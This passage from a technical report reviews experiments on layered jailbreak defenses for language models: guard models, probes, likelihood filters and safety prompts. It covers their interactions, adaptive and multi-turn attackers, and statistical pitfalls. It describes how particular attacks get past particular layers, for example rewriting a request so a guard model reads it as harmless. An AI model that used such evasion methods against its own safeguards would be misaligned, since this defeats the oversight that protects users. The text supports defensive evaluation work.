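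The last step is a full factorial on the layers that survive, which takes eight runs for three layers or 16 for four. The experimenter should fix the rejected layers in one setting, normally off, and report that setting. Before rejecting a layer, the experimenter should consider whether its near-zero estimate could be the sum of two large effects with opposite signs, as Sengupta warns. The choice of attacks also matters, since any screening on fluent prompts would reject the likelihood filter.

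### Eliminating layers stage by stage

Luo and Han compared 15 defenses to find a good combination, so they did not need to estimate each defense's effect. Two of the defenses can work on either the input or the output, which gives 17 on/off switches and 131,072 possible settings before considering order. They attacked 41 defended configurations (own count).

Luo and Han's procedure, CASCADE, eliminates candidates in steps. They first measured how much each defense, and each combination within a stage, worsened the model's answers to ordinary requests, and kept the four of each size that worsened them least. This eliminated four of the 15 defenses before any were tested against attacks. They then tested the remaining defenses and combinations against five representative attacks, one stage at a time, and chose a preferred set for each stage according to whether security, answer quality or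 memory use mattered most. Finally, they combined the preferred sets across stages, selected again by answer quality, and attacked eight of the resulting stacks.

The best compromise for security cut attack success by an average of 97.4% across the five attacks and two models. It had two input guards, a self-reminder that adds a safety instruction to the user's prompt, and three output guards. Without the self-reminder, the same stack cut attack success by 95.9%.

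This procedure may discard a defense that helps only in combination with others. One candidate, an optimized text added to the prompt, reduced attack success by 2.1% on its own. When added after the self-reminder and a set of example refusals, it raised the reduction from 21.9% to 27.6%. It also made ordinary answers worse, and Luo and Han never tested it with any guard. They acknowledge that their procedure finds the best overall stack only if the stages are independent, and that two individually weak choices could be strong together.

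The published results happen to contain a complete factorial of three stages, with two input guards, the self-reminder and two output guards. The table shows how many of 100 behaviors the SequentialBreak attack succeeded on. This attack hides a harmful request in a chain of other prompts.

| Stages on | Vicuna-7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Input guards | 19 | 21 |
| Self-reminder | 96 | 98 |
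| Output guards | 56 | 55 |
| Input guards and self-reminder | 17 | 16 |
| Input and output guards | 20 | 16 |
| Self-reminder and output guards | 56 | 48 |
| All three | 9 | 6 |

The reminder alone stops 4 attacks on one model and 2 on the other. When both kinds of guard are also on, it stops 11 and 10, more than half of the attacks that get past the guards. A screening rule that kept only layers with a clear effect of their own against this attack would have dropped the reminder.

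Some of this apparent synergy comes from counting an attack on a behavior as successful if any of 36 queries works, which puts the undefended success rate at 100%. Luo and Han also report the average success rate when the attack tries each of its three templates once. By that measure, the reminder alone lowers attack success from 52% to 31% on Vicuna-7B and from 86% to 77% on GPT-3.5, so it clearly helps on its own, at least on Vicuna-7B. They don't give the corresponding figures for the combined stages, so the interaction on this measure is unknown.

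Against ReNeLLM, an attack that uses a language model to write nested prompts, the reminder seems to weaken the defense. With two input guards and three output guards, the attack succeeds on 1 of 100 behaviors on each model. Adding the reminder raises this to 5 on Vicuna-7B and 7 on GPT-3.5. Luo and Han mention that a layer that changes the prompt could affect how an output guard behaves, which would make this a case of interference between layers.

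The counts are small, however. Even if no behavior changed in the other direction, McNemar's test would give p-values of 0.13 for the first increase and 0.03 for the second (own arithmetic). In the same set of results, input guards alone allowed no successes on either model against another attack, but 3 behaviors succeeded on each when output guards were added. Output guards can only block, so something else must have differed between the runs, and Luo and Han don't explain it. Differences of a few behaviors in these results are therefore weak evidence for any interaction.

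### Covering arrays

Software testers who face too many combinations often want to know only whether some combination breaks the program, and the designs they use resemble fractional factorial designs. *Orthogonal Arrays* (2025) defines an orthogonal array of strength t as a table in which any t columns contain every combination of settings equally often. The eight-run design that Ho and colleagues used for four components has strength three, because all eight combinations of settings for any three components appear exactly once.

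A covering array requires only that, for any t layers, every combination of their settings appear at least once, which takes fewer runs. Six runs are enough to cover every pair among seven layers. One run has every layer off. In the other five, each layer is on in three runs, and no two layers are on in the same three. Any two layers are both on in at least one run, because two groups of three out of five must overlap, and each is on in at least one run without the other, because their groups differ. Five runs contain ten different groups of three, so this six-run design can cover up to ten layers.

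These runs can reveal a fault that appears whenever two particular layers are on together, such as the lost access to the agent's memory in Bhowmik's combined defenses. One run is enough to spot a stack that crashes or refuses everything. But six runs are too few to estimate seven main effects and an average, so a covering array doesn't show whether a layer lowers attack success by 5 points or 30. An experimenter could use a covering array as a quick check that the layers work together at all, then use the rest of the budget for a fractional factorial design that can estimate their effects.

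## Attacking each combination separately

An experimental design determines which configurations to run, but an adaptive attacker searches for new prompts whenever the layers change. Each configuration then faces different prompts, and "two layers fail together" can mean more than one thing. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three easily confused quantities and measure all three on one stack.

### Three quantities that sound alike

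An experimenter can attack two layers separately and record which behaviors the attacks succeed on in both cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed call this behavior-level co-vulnerability. To measure prompt-level co-failure, the experimenter gives both layers the same prompts and checks whether they fail on the same ones. The assembled-stack residual is the attack success rate when the attacker searches for attacks against the complete system, which is what a company faces.

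Suppose an attack on a filter alone succeeds on 60 of 100 behaviors, and an attack on a guard model alone succeeds on the same 60. Suppose also that each layer blocks every prompt that got past the other. An attacker who faces both layers needs new prompts that pass both, and might find them for all 60 behaviors or for none.

Suppose the two layers are identical copies of one filter. Any prompt that passes one copy passes the other, so an attack on the pair still succeeds on about 60 behaviors. But searches involve luck, so two separate searches that each succeed on 60 behaviors might have only 45 in common.

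| Quantity | Filter and guard model | Two copies of one filter |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviors that fall in both separate attacks | 60 | 45 |
| Prompts that pass one layer and also pass the other | none | all |
| Behaviors that fall when the attacker faces the pair | 0 to 60 | about 60 |

The results in one row can't be worked out from those in another. For example, someone who predicted the copies' joint rate from the separate attacks would expect 45%, measure 60%, and wrongly conclude that the copies weaken each other.

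### Seven layers and fourteen configurations

The stack contained the likelihood filter, a filter for unusual tokens, a probe in the middle of the network and another near its start, a guard model, a safety prompt and the perturbation aggregator. Alotaibi and Ahmed applied these layers to Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, two open-weight models from 2023. They made Vicuna the main target because its refusal training is weak, and nobody can tell whether two layers fail together if attacks almost never succeed.

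Their main attack, the long search discussed above, was a genetic search run with knowledge of the layers in place, with three repeats on 100 behaviors. On Vicuna, they attacked 14 of the 128 possible configurations (own count): the bare model, each layer alone, four pairs, the six layers other than the guard model together, and the full stack. They fixed the hypotheses and the main pairs before the first run, and later added one pair because a planned one included a layer that let almost nothing through.

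The attack success rate against the bare model was 74% (95% interval 69% to 79%). It was 3% with only the guard model added, 65% with only the aggregator, and between 72% and 75% with any other single layer.

### Two predictions for the same stack

The table compares the measured rates on Vicuna with three baselines. The last column is this report's own arithmetic.

| Layers on | Measured | Best single layer | All separate attacks succeed | Product rule |
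|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 57% | 65% | 47% | 64% |
| Likelihood filter and unusual-token filter | 72% | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 73% | 67% | 74% |
| Middle probe and safety prompt | 76% | 73% | 67% | 74% |
| Unusual-token filter and aggregator | 66% | 65% | 59% | 65% |

With all seven layers on, every success rate is too close to zero to tell the baselines apart. Rates are higher against the six-layer stack, where the attacker succeeded on 57.3% of attempts, compared with the 47.3% on which all six separate attacks had succeeded (p = 0.0018). The four pairs also let more through than expected from the separate attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that estimates based on single-layer tests overstate how well a stack works.

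However, their prediction has the same weakness as the one for the two identical filters. It requires every search to succeed, so each added search is another chance to fail by bad luck. Two searches against the bare model would both succeed on only about 67% of behaviors, given the correlation of 0.62 between repeated searches (own arithmetic). That is 7 points below the rate for one search, even without any layers. The gaps for the four pairs are 7 to 9 points. Six searches against the bare model would all succeed on about 56% of behaviors, assuming that each behavior has a fixed chance of success and that these chances follow a beta distribution (own arithmetic).

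The problem is especially clear in two of the pairs, because filters and probes can only block. Any prompt that passes both layers also passes each one alone. If the searches always found a working prompt where one existed, attacks on such a pair could never succeed on more behaviors than the number on which both separate attacks succeeded. The excess must therefore come from searches that missed a working prompt or from noise in the answers and grades, so it can't show that one layer made the other worse.

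The product rule avoids this problem by comparing each layer with the bare model. For six layers, it multiplies the undefended rate by every layer's ratio to that rate:

0.74 × (0.75/0.74)² × (0.74/0.74) × (0.73/0.74) × (0.72/0.74) × (0.65/0.74) ≈ 0.64

By this baseline, the six-layer stack is about 7 points better than predicted instead of 10 points worse, and all four pairs are within 2 points of their predictions. When each configuration faces different prompts, the rule no longer describes independent blocking, but it still gives the no-interaction prediction on the ratio scale.

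The 64% prediction is much less certain than it looks, because the calculation in effect divides by the undefended rate five times. Raising that rate by one percentage point lowers the prediction by about four. An undefended rate of 75.7% would give a prediction of 57%, the measured value. The ends of the undefended rate's interval would give predictions of 91% and 46% if the other rates stayed the same (own arithmetic). That range is too wide, since all the rates come from the same behaviors and would tend to move together. Even so, the experiment doesn't establish an interaction among the six layers in either direction.

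### Unequal search

The undefended rate may also be too low. Each search against a defended system started from the final prompts of the search against the bare model, so the defended configurations received more search in total. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore treat the undefended rate as a minimum.

Chouldechova and colleagues warn that success rates from unequal numbers of attempts measure different things. In one published comparison they examine, one attack seemed to succeed on 89% of requests and another on 31%, but the first had 392 attempts per request and the second had one.

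On Vicuna, the extra search seems to have mattered little. In one of the three repeats, Alotaibi and Ahmed tried the final prompts from every search on the bare model. Prompts from the search against the bare model succeeded 76% of the time, and those from the seven longer searches averaged 73% (own arithmetic). The longer searches were run with a safety layer in place, so they aren't quite equivalent to longer searches against the bare model.

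On Llama-2, attacks succeeded 15% of the time against the bare model and 50% of the time against the aggregator alone, but most of this gap came from better prompts. When the prompts found by the search against the aggregator were used on the bare model, 42% succeeded. The same prompts succeeded 53% of the time against the aggregator, and chance could explain that difference (p = 0.09).

The product rule would be meaningless on Llama-2, because it would treat the aggregator as multiplying attack success by 3.4. Attacks on the six-layer Llama-2 stack succeeded 6.3% of the time, compared with 5.3% for the safety prompt alone and 1.3% when all separate attacks were required to succeed. An experimenter can prevent this confusion by searching for attacks on the bare model for as long as on the other configurations.

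### What a second layer adds

None of the four pairs on Vicuna did better than the stronger of its two layers alone. Three pairs contain only layers that had no clear effect alone, and the fourth combines one such layer with the aggregator. No pair combined two layers that each worked against this attack, so the result is only weak evidence about whether such a pair would help.

Luo and Han tested pairs of working layers, and in all eight pairs of guards for which they report results, the pair reduced attack success by more than its stronger member did alone. For example, LlamaGuard and WildGuard, two guard models checking the output, cut attack success by 67.0% and 70.8% alone and by 83.7% together. If the two guards blocked attacks independently, the reduction would be about 90% (own arithmetic, and rough because the figures are averages over five attacks and two models). However, Luo and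 Han selected their attacks using undefended models, and they acknowledge this may miss attacks aimed at a particular defense. When attacks don't adapt, adding a guard that can only block should never help the attacker, so any difference in which attacks the guards block shows up as a gain.

The six-layer stack on Vicuna also did better than its best single layer, the aggregator (57.3% against 64.7%). Alotaibi and Ahmed report no test of this difference, and the two 95% intervals overlap (51% to 62% and 59% to 70%). If the gain is real, it must come from layers that appeared to give no benefit when used alone.

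Their tests on shared prompts suggest the safety prompt and the middle probe as candidates to combine with the aggregator. Prompts from the search against the aggregator succeeded 74% of the time on the bare model, but 61% with the safety prompt and 59% with the middle probe. An attacker who adapts to the aggregator may therefore end up with prompts that other layers can stop. This evidence comes from only 100 prompts in a single repeat, and an attacker facing all three layers could adapt again. A full factorial of the three layers would show whether the combination still helps against such an attacker. Five of its eight searches already exist, and the other three would take up to 648,000 candidate prompts (own arithmetic).

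### Testing the bare model on the same prompts

Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 800 prompts, 100 from each of eight searches, to every layer and to the bare Vicuna model. This measures prompt-level co-failure. In the last column below, 1 means that the layer changed no outcome.

| Layer | Prompts blocked | Attack success | Correlation with the bare model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.5% | – |
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
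| Early probe | 0 | 73.5% | 1.000 |
| Unusual-token filter | 7 | 72.8% | 0.981 |
| Middle probe | 30 | 71.1% | 0.942 |
| Safety prompt | 0 | 71.3% | 0.645 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0 | 57.0% | 0.440 |
| Guard model | 786 | 1.4% | 0.071 |

The likelihood filter and the early probe have identical results only because neither changed any outcomes. The safety prompt and the middle probe have nearly equal success rates, but the safety prompt changed many outcomes in both directions, while the probe changed almost none.

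The control also explains most of the correlations between layers. For 18 of the 21 pairs, the correlation between the two layers is within 0.04 of the smaller of their correlations with the bare model. The other three are the pairs formed from the safety prompt, the aggregator and the guard model, all of which intervene. Most of the correlations that appear to compare two mechanisms therefore reflect only how often each one acts.

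The same problem affects conclusions about whether attacks transfer. Prompts found by a search succeeded 71.7% of the time against the layer the search had targeted and 69.5% against the others, excluding the guard model. Most of those other layers were leaving the model's answers unchanged, so the small drop is weak evidence that the attack easily defeats unfamiliar defenses.

A missing baseline can mislead even when there is no adaptive attack. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, sent unsafe requests to six open models with and without 11 defenses. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 7.5% of the requests with no defense and 7.0% with a perplexity check, which is a kind of likelihood filter. Without the baseline, the 7.0% would look like good protection. The same model accepted 31.5% when the requests first went through a paraphrasing step meant as a defense.

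Prompt-level comparisons can be informative when the layers respond to the attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares the scores that several classifiers gave to jailbreak attempts. The errors of a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and a separate classifier were more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a small classifier gave the lowest attack success rate, lower than that of a combination of separate classifiers that used more compute. Alotaibi and Ahmed's statement that nobody had measured this condition for any pair of safeguards is therefore too broad. However, the system averages the scores of the probe and the small classifier, so its attack success rate doesn't show what would happen if either could block an attack on its own.

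### False refusals need no search

Harmless prompts involve no attacker, so every configuration can receive the same ones, and differences in attack search can't affect the refusal rates. The false refusals on Vicuna are therefore better evidence of an interaction than the attack results.

| Harmless prompts and layers | Refused by at least one layer alone | Product rule (own arithmetic) | Measured |
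|---|---|---|---|
| 100 matched prompts, all seven layers | 60% | 68% | 83% |
| 100 matched prompts, six layers without the guard model | 56% | 61% | 82% |
| 400 prompts from a separate benchmark, all seven layers | 90% | 92% | 99.5% |

The two baselines lead to different conclusions about the attacks, but here the stack does worse than predicted under both. The full stack refused every matched prompt that at least one layer refused alone, plus 23 more. If each of those 23 changes had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all of them going the same way would be about one in four million (own arithmetic).

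Against the genetic search, the guard model alone had an attack success rate of 3.0% and refused 26% of the matched harmless prompts. Adding the other six layers lowered the attack success rate to 2.3% and raised refusals to 83%. The difference in attack success is within the noise, so in this test the six extra layers greatly increased refusals without measurably improving protection. They might help more against a second family of attack, which got past the guard model 19% of the time, but Alotaibi and Ahmed report only single-layer results for that attack.

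The paper attributes the extra refusals to the safety prompt and the aggregator, which change how the model generates its answer. It also suggests that these layers alter the activations the probes read, but this conflicts with its setup, in which the probes always score the original prompt under the default system prompt. The guard model can't be the main cause either, because removing it lowers the rate only from 83% to 82%.

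The system might answer a harmless request when it uses either the safety prompt or the aggregator's garbled copies, but refuse it when it uses both. Alotaibi and Ahmed have already measured false refusals for the bare model and for each of these layers alone (20% for the aggregator). Running both layers together on the same 100 harmless prompts would complete the four configurations needed to measure their interaction directly.

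## Interactions that depend on the attacker

Two layers can interact one way against one kind of attack and another way against a different kind. An experimenter can measure this by treating the attacker as a further factor. "Attacker" here means a method of attack together with its budget and its knowledge of the system, because an adaptive attacker's prompts change with every configuration. The layer-by-layer-by-attacker interaction is

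(interaction of the two layers under attacker 2) − (their interaction under attacker 1)

If a safety prompt and an output check have an interaction of +28 percentage points against attacker 1 and −8 against attacker 2, the interaction is 36 points lower against attacker 2. The self-reminder that Luo and Han tested may be a real example of an interaction that depends on the attacker, since it strengthened a guarded stack against one attack and seemed to weaken a similar stack against another. With two attackers, estimating this difference takes as many attempts as estimating an interaction among three layers.

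A simpler dependence, where a layer works against one attacker but not another, can matter just as much. If attackers can choose their method, this is enough to create synergy between layers.

### When the attacker chooses the method

In this invented example, layer A stops most attempts at attack 1, and layer B stops most attempts at attack 2. Attack 3 succeeds half the time with or without either layer.

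| Layers on | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Better of 1 and 2 | Attack 3 | Best of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| A | 5% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 5% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| A and B | 5% | 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | −55 | 0 | −10 |

Against attack 1, layer A removes 55 points with or without layer B, and B has no effect. Against attack 2, the effects of A and B are reversed. The interaction between A and B is therefore zero under each attack, and so is the three-way interaction between A, B and the attacker.

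Now suppose the attacker knows which layers are on and picks the better of the first two attacks. Either layer alone leaves attack success at 60%, but both together lower it to 5%, so the interaction is 5 − 60 − 60 + 60 = −55 points. The synergy arises because each layer blocks the attack that the attacker would otherwise switch to, even though neither layer changes how the other works. An engineer who tested only attack 1 would conclude that B was useless, and removing it would let attack 2 succeed 60% of the time.

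Adding attack 3 to the attacker's options shrinks the interaction to −10 points, although the layers and the first two sets of results are unchanged. A worst-case interaction therefore applies only to the attacks tested, and an attack left out of the test can be serious. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) report in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* that a stack which stopped ordinary attacks failed in 71% of cases against an attack aimed at the whole stack.

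The attacker's choice can also create redundancy. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time with no layers, 50% with either layer alone and 10% with both shows no interaction in percentage points. If the attacker can switch to attack 3, the success rate against both layers rises to 50%, and the interaction becomes +40 percentage points.

Some attackers can try both methods on the same behavior instead of choosing one. If attacks 1 and 2 succeed independently, at least one works on 84% of behaviors with no layers, 62% with either layer and about 10% with both. The interaction is then −30 points instead of −55. An experimenter who reports a worst case should say whether the attacker picks one method for the whole test or can try several on each behavior.

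### One set of layers, three attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested single layers on Vicuna-7B against several attacks, so we can look for this pattern in real data. The fluent search is their main genetic search. The other two attacks are the fixed nonsense suffix and the one in which a language model rewrites its own prompts.

| Layer on | Fluent search | Fixed suffix | Rewriting model |
|---|---|---|---|
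| None | 74% | 32% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 0% | 24% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 29% | 21% |
| Safety prompt | 75% | 13% | 7% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 5% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 0% | 19% |

The likelihood filter blocks every suffix prompt and no fluent ones, so it is a complete defense in one column and has no clear effect in the others.

The rewriting attack got past the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the fluent search. Until the rewriting attack, the guard model had looked like the only dependable layer. Across 300 paired attempts, 55 succeeded only with the rewriting attack and 6 only with the fluent search. A larger budget can't explain the difference, since the rewriting attack tried only a thirtieth as many candidates. Alotaibi and Ahmed's explanation is that the fluent search surrounds an unchanged request with framing sentences, which the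 guard model flags as a jailbreak, while the rewriting attack changes the request itself so that it reads as harmless.

The paper adds that the guard model is still useful against the rewriting attack because 81% of attempts fail, but 78% fail with no layer at all. The guard model lowers the success rate by about 71 points against the fluent search and only 3 against the rewriting attack, so changing the attacker changes the guard model's effect by 68 points (own arithmetic). The 3-point estimate may be too low. If the rewriting attack's searches against defended models had the same head start as the fluent ones, its 22% success rate against the bare model understates the rate it could reach there with equal search.

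The safety prompt has the opposite pattern. It had no measurable effect on the fluent search but cut the rewriting attack's success rate from 22% to 7%, more than any other layer. These two layers therefore resemble A and B in the invented example. Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't run the rewriting attack against any combination of layers, but the product rule gives the success rate to expect from each attack against the pair if the layers don't interact (own arithmetic).

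| Layers on | Fluent search | Rewriting model | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 74% |
| Safety prompt | 75% | 7% | 75% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 19% |
| Both (predicted) | 3% | 6% | 6% |

Applying the product rule to the last column instead would predict about 20% for the pair. An attacker who could choose between the methods would do much worse than predicted against both layers together, even with no interaction under either method. Testing with the fluent search alone would suggest dropping the safety prompt, which also causes many false refusals. Whether to keep it depends partly on how well it blocks a longer rewriting attack. The rewriting attack may have run out of tries, since it had only 24 candidates per behavior, whereas the fluent search had 720 and got past the same prompt easily.

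A layer's effectiveness can also depend on the target model. Layers that read only the text of a request blocked the same share of each kind of attack on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2. The middle probe, which reads the model's activations, blocked none of the fluent prompts on Vicuna but about half on Llama-2. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a layer's measured strength is specific to the combination of stack, attacker and target model. Each of their attackers used a single method, so the results don't cover an attacker who switches methods during the search.

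### An attacker for each layer

Researchers can also study this dependence by building one attacker for each layer and testing whether each attacker does better only when its target layer is on. Yingyan He did this for the three layers of the building-regulations assistant, and declared beforehand which files each attacker could inspect, which fields of the graph layer's table it could see and how many test queries it could make.

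The retrieval attacker rewrote its documents to look more relevant and less like outliers. The graph attacker moved the false value to a quantity that the layer's table didn't cover. The generation attacker placed a supporting sentence beside each false claim, so that the classifier checking the answer would find evidence for it. For comparison, Yingyan He reran the untuned attack in the same batch, because restarting the system could change the outcome for 8 of 72 questions, more than the gain of 5 that the test was meant to detect.

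With no layers on, tuning did not make the attacks stronger. The untuned attack succeeded in 34 of 216 answers, the retrieval attacker in 26 of 213, the generation attacker in 19 of 213 and the graph attacker in 1 of 96. The graph attacker found a suitable quantity for only 32 of the 72 questions. With all layers on, the retrieval layer stopped every injected passage from reaching the language model, so the test couldn't show whether tuning helped against the other two layers.

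Yingyan He therefore repeated the comparison with only the generation layer on. The retrieval and graph attackers served as negative controls. The layers they were built to evade were off, so any improvement they showed had to have another cause. The table counts the answers that the generation layer let through, whether or not the attack succeeded.

| Attacker | Its target layer | Untuned attack, same questions | Tuned attack |
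|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | off | 5 of 213 | 18 of 213 |
| Graph | off | 3 of 96 | 10 of 96 |
| Generation | on | 5 of 213 | 17 of 213 |

Given the controls, the increase from 5 to 17 is weak evidence that the generation attacker had learned to satisfy the classifier, because the retrieval attacker, which made no attempt to do so, went from 5 to 18. With no layers on, the tuned documents left the correct value in the answer more often than the untuned ones did, so one possible reason for the retrieval attacker's increase is that more answers agreed with the official text.

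The generation attacker needed to succeed on at least five questions where the untuned attack failed, and it succeeded on none. This doesn't show that the generation layer resists attackers who adapt to it. The attacker was supposed to use the classifier's verdicts to revise its documents, but that feedback loop was never connected. The program recorded verdicts on 355 passages and didn't use them. The test also had little power, since the layer let through only about 2% of answers under the untuned attack.

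The experiment also had no attacker that targeted the weakness it exposed, which is that none of the three layers checks the graph descriptions. It tested the four attackers on only three of the eight configurations (no layers, all layers and the generation layer alone), so it can't show how any pair of layers interacts against a tuned attacker. Showing that would require testing all 32 combinations of attacker and configuration (own count).

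### Single-turn and multi-turn attacks

The models in these experiments are small or come from a single provider. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for Cisco, which sells AI security products, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attackers on 15 commercial models. A single-turn attacker sends one prompt, while a multi-turn attacker continues the conversation and adapts to the replies, for example by rephrasing a refused request or splitting it into parts. The study used 2,006 single-turn prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. The table shows results for six of the 15 models.

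| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning perform almost identically under single-turn attacks but differ by 80 points under multi-turn attacks. Newer versions have since replaced several of the 15 models, but the comparison suggests the choice of attacker can still reverse a ranking of modern systems.

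The two Grok rows come closest to an on/off experiment. A company can switch reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before answering, on or off, though it is not a safety layer. Reasoning lowers attack success by 10 percentage points under single-turn attacks and by 45 under multi-turn attacks, so its interaction with the attacker is −35 points. The effect is also proportionally larger under multi-turn attacks, where reasoning removes 51% of successes, compared with 30% under single-turn attacks (own arithmetic).

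However, the two tests may differ in more than the number of turns. All three of Amazon's Nova models did better under multi-turn attacks, by 26 to 35 points. An attacker who can stop after one turn shouldn't do worse when allowed more, so differences in the requests or in how successes were counted probably explain part of the gap. Conley and Chang say their comparison is not causal. They also calculated their confidence intervals as if the multi-turn attacks were independent, although the attacks come from 1,456 conversations with nearly five attacks each.

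They recommend that developers publish attack success for each family of multi-turn strategies, such as role-play or gradual escalation. Their main evidence is that the most and least vulnerable models differ by 80 to 89 points within every family. This is weak evidence, because the same gaps would appear if some models were more vulnerable to every kind of attack, and Grok without reasoning was highly vulnerable to all five families. A better argument would be that the ranking of models changes from one family to the next.

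*APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that make payments, offers stronger evidence for separate reporting. In six categories of attack on the model alone, unauthorized transfers rose from 10 in about 36,600 single-turn attempts to 130 in about 34,900 multi-turn attempts, a 14-fold increase in the rate (own arithmetic). But one technique, forged receipts, accounts for 112 of the 130 multi-turn transfers and only 1 of the 10 single-turn transfers. Without it, the counts are 18 and 9, a difference that could be due to chance. The 112 transfers also came from one cluster of sessions, so they are much weaker evidence than 112 independent successes would be.

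Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and system prompts of a finished product, so they did not measure how safety layers interact. Chang told Help Net Security, in *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, that guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it". Cisco would have to run the same two tests with the guardrails on to find out how much they reduce the risk and whether they reduce it equally for both kinds of attacker.

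### Averages and worst cases

The most informative report gives the attack success rate for every combination of configuration and attacker. Readers can then calculate the summary that fits their situation, including one for an attacker who chooses the attack that works best against each configuration.

An average over attackers suits a company whose attackers use a known mix of methods and don't switch when a layer blocks them, and the weights should come from that mix. Counting each tested method equally gives extra weight to whichever kind of attack the researchers implemented several times.

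In percentage points, the interaction calculated from success rates averaged over attacks equals the average of the interactions under each attack. In the invented example, an equal mix of attacks 1 and 2 succeeds 60% of the time with no layers, 32.5% with either layer and 5% with both, so the interaction is still zero. On the ratio scale, averaging can create an interaction. The product rule predicts 32.5 × 32.5 / 60 = 17.6% for both layers, so the measured 5% looks like strong synergy, even though the product rule holds exactly under each attack separately.

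The worst case suits a company that faces determined attackers, but it is harder to estimate. Suppose two attacks each have a true success rate of 20% and the experimenter makes 100 attempts with each. The higher of the two measured rates will average about 22%, because the experimenter selects the luckier attack. With ten equally strong attacks, it will average about 26% (own arithmetic). This bias disappears if one attack is far ahead of the rest, so the size of the bias can differ between configurations and produce an interaction that isn't real. To avoid this, the experimenter can use half of the behaviors to find the strongest attack on each configuration and the other half to measure its success rate.

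### How the interaction changes with the budget

Both summaries also depend on how much effort each attacker is allowed. A budget curve plots attack success against that effort, measured as the number of attempts, candidate prompts, conversation turns or planted documents.

Yingyan He tested an attack on the text passages against the undefended assistant, with one, three or five planted documents per question. Attack success rose from 13% to 16% and then 24% (own arithmetic, averaging the two halves of the questions). With one planted document, the assistant already cited it every time. Adding more raised the planted share of the cited sources from about 22% to 42%. This part of the experiment had no layers on, so it doesn't show whether any layer would make attack success rise less as planted documents are added.

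For repeated jailbreak attempts, *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) cites a finding by Yang and colleagues that success follows a curve of the form

S(k) = M − D × e^(−ck)

where k is the number of attempts, M is the ceiling that success approaches and c is how quickly it gets there. D sets the starting point, and if D equals M, the curve starts at zero. A layer can lower the ceiling, so that some behaviors stay out of reach however long the attacker continues, or it can reduce c, so that the attacker needs more attempts to reach the same ceiling.

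In an invented example, two layers each reduce c to a fifth of its value, so c falls from 0.5 to 0.1 with either layer alone and to 0.02 with both. The ceiling is always 80%.

| Attempts per behavior | No layers | Either layer alone | Both layers | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73.4% | 31.5% | 7.6% | +18 |
| 20 | 80.0% | 69.2% | 26.4% | −32 |
| 100 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 69.2% | −11 |
| 500 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0 |

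The same two layers seem redundant when the attacker makes 5 attempts, synergistic at 20, and ineffective at 500. Comparing the number of attempts the attacker needs to reach a given success rate avoids this inconsistency. At every success rate below the ceiling, each layer alone multiplies that number by 5, and both together multiply it by 25.

A budget curve also helps distinguish a layer that blocks an attack from a search that stopped too early. On Llama-2, Alotaibi and Ahmed's fluent search found no prompt that passed the middle probe for 48 of 100 behaviors. The search had succeeded on only one of those 48 against the bare model, so they count the 48 as unfinished searches and don't credit the probe with blocking them. None of 300 attempts got through the full Llama-2 stack, and they likewise report only that they found no successful attack within the stated budget, since a longer search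 might find one.

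## Separating interactions from shared training data and other common causes

Two layers can let the same attacks through even if their mechanisms have little in common. This can happen because some harmful requests easily get answered whatever the defense, or because the developers trained both layers on the same examples. A factorial experiment measures the resulting overlap correctly, but the four success rates don't show what caused it.

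### Easy and hard behaviors

Suppose half the behaviors in a test set are easy for an attacker and half are hard. Every attack succeeds against the system with neither layer. Each of two layers lets through 90% of the attacks on easy behaviors and 10% of those on hard ones, and within each group the layers block attacks independently.

| Behaviors | Either layer alone | Product rule for both | Measured with both |
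|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 81% | 81% |
| Hard | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| All | 50% | 25% | 41% |

The product rule holds exactly within each group but not for the whole set, where 41% of attacks succeed instead of 25%. If we code each success as 1 and each failure as 0, the correlation between the two layers' results is

(0.41 − 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.50 × 0.50) = 0.64

A company that runs both layers does face the 41%. But the overlap comes from the behaviors, so replacing one layer with a different mechanism will reduce it only if different behaviors are hard for the new layer.

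Software engineers met this problem when they had several teams write the same program independently, hoping that the versions would fail on different inputs. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) credits Eckhardt and Lee with showing that differences in difficulty alone can make independently written versions fail together. Knight and Leveson found such shared failures in an experiment. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated that experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Many programs again failed on the same inputs, often where the specification was hard or ambiguous. A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 in a million tests.

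### Repeating an attack with no layer on

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how much correlation exists without any safety layers by comparing their three repeated searches on the bare Vicuna-7B model with each other. The correlations between runs were 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, which average to the 0.62 mentioned earlier. The correlation between two layers is evidence about the layers only if it exceeds this average.

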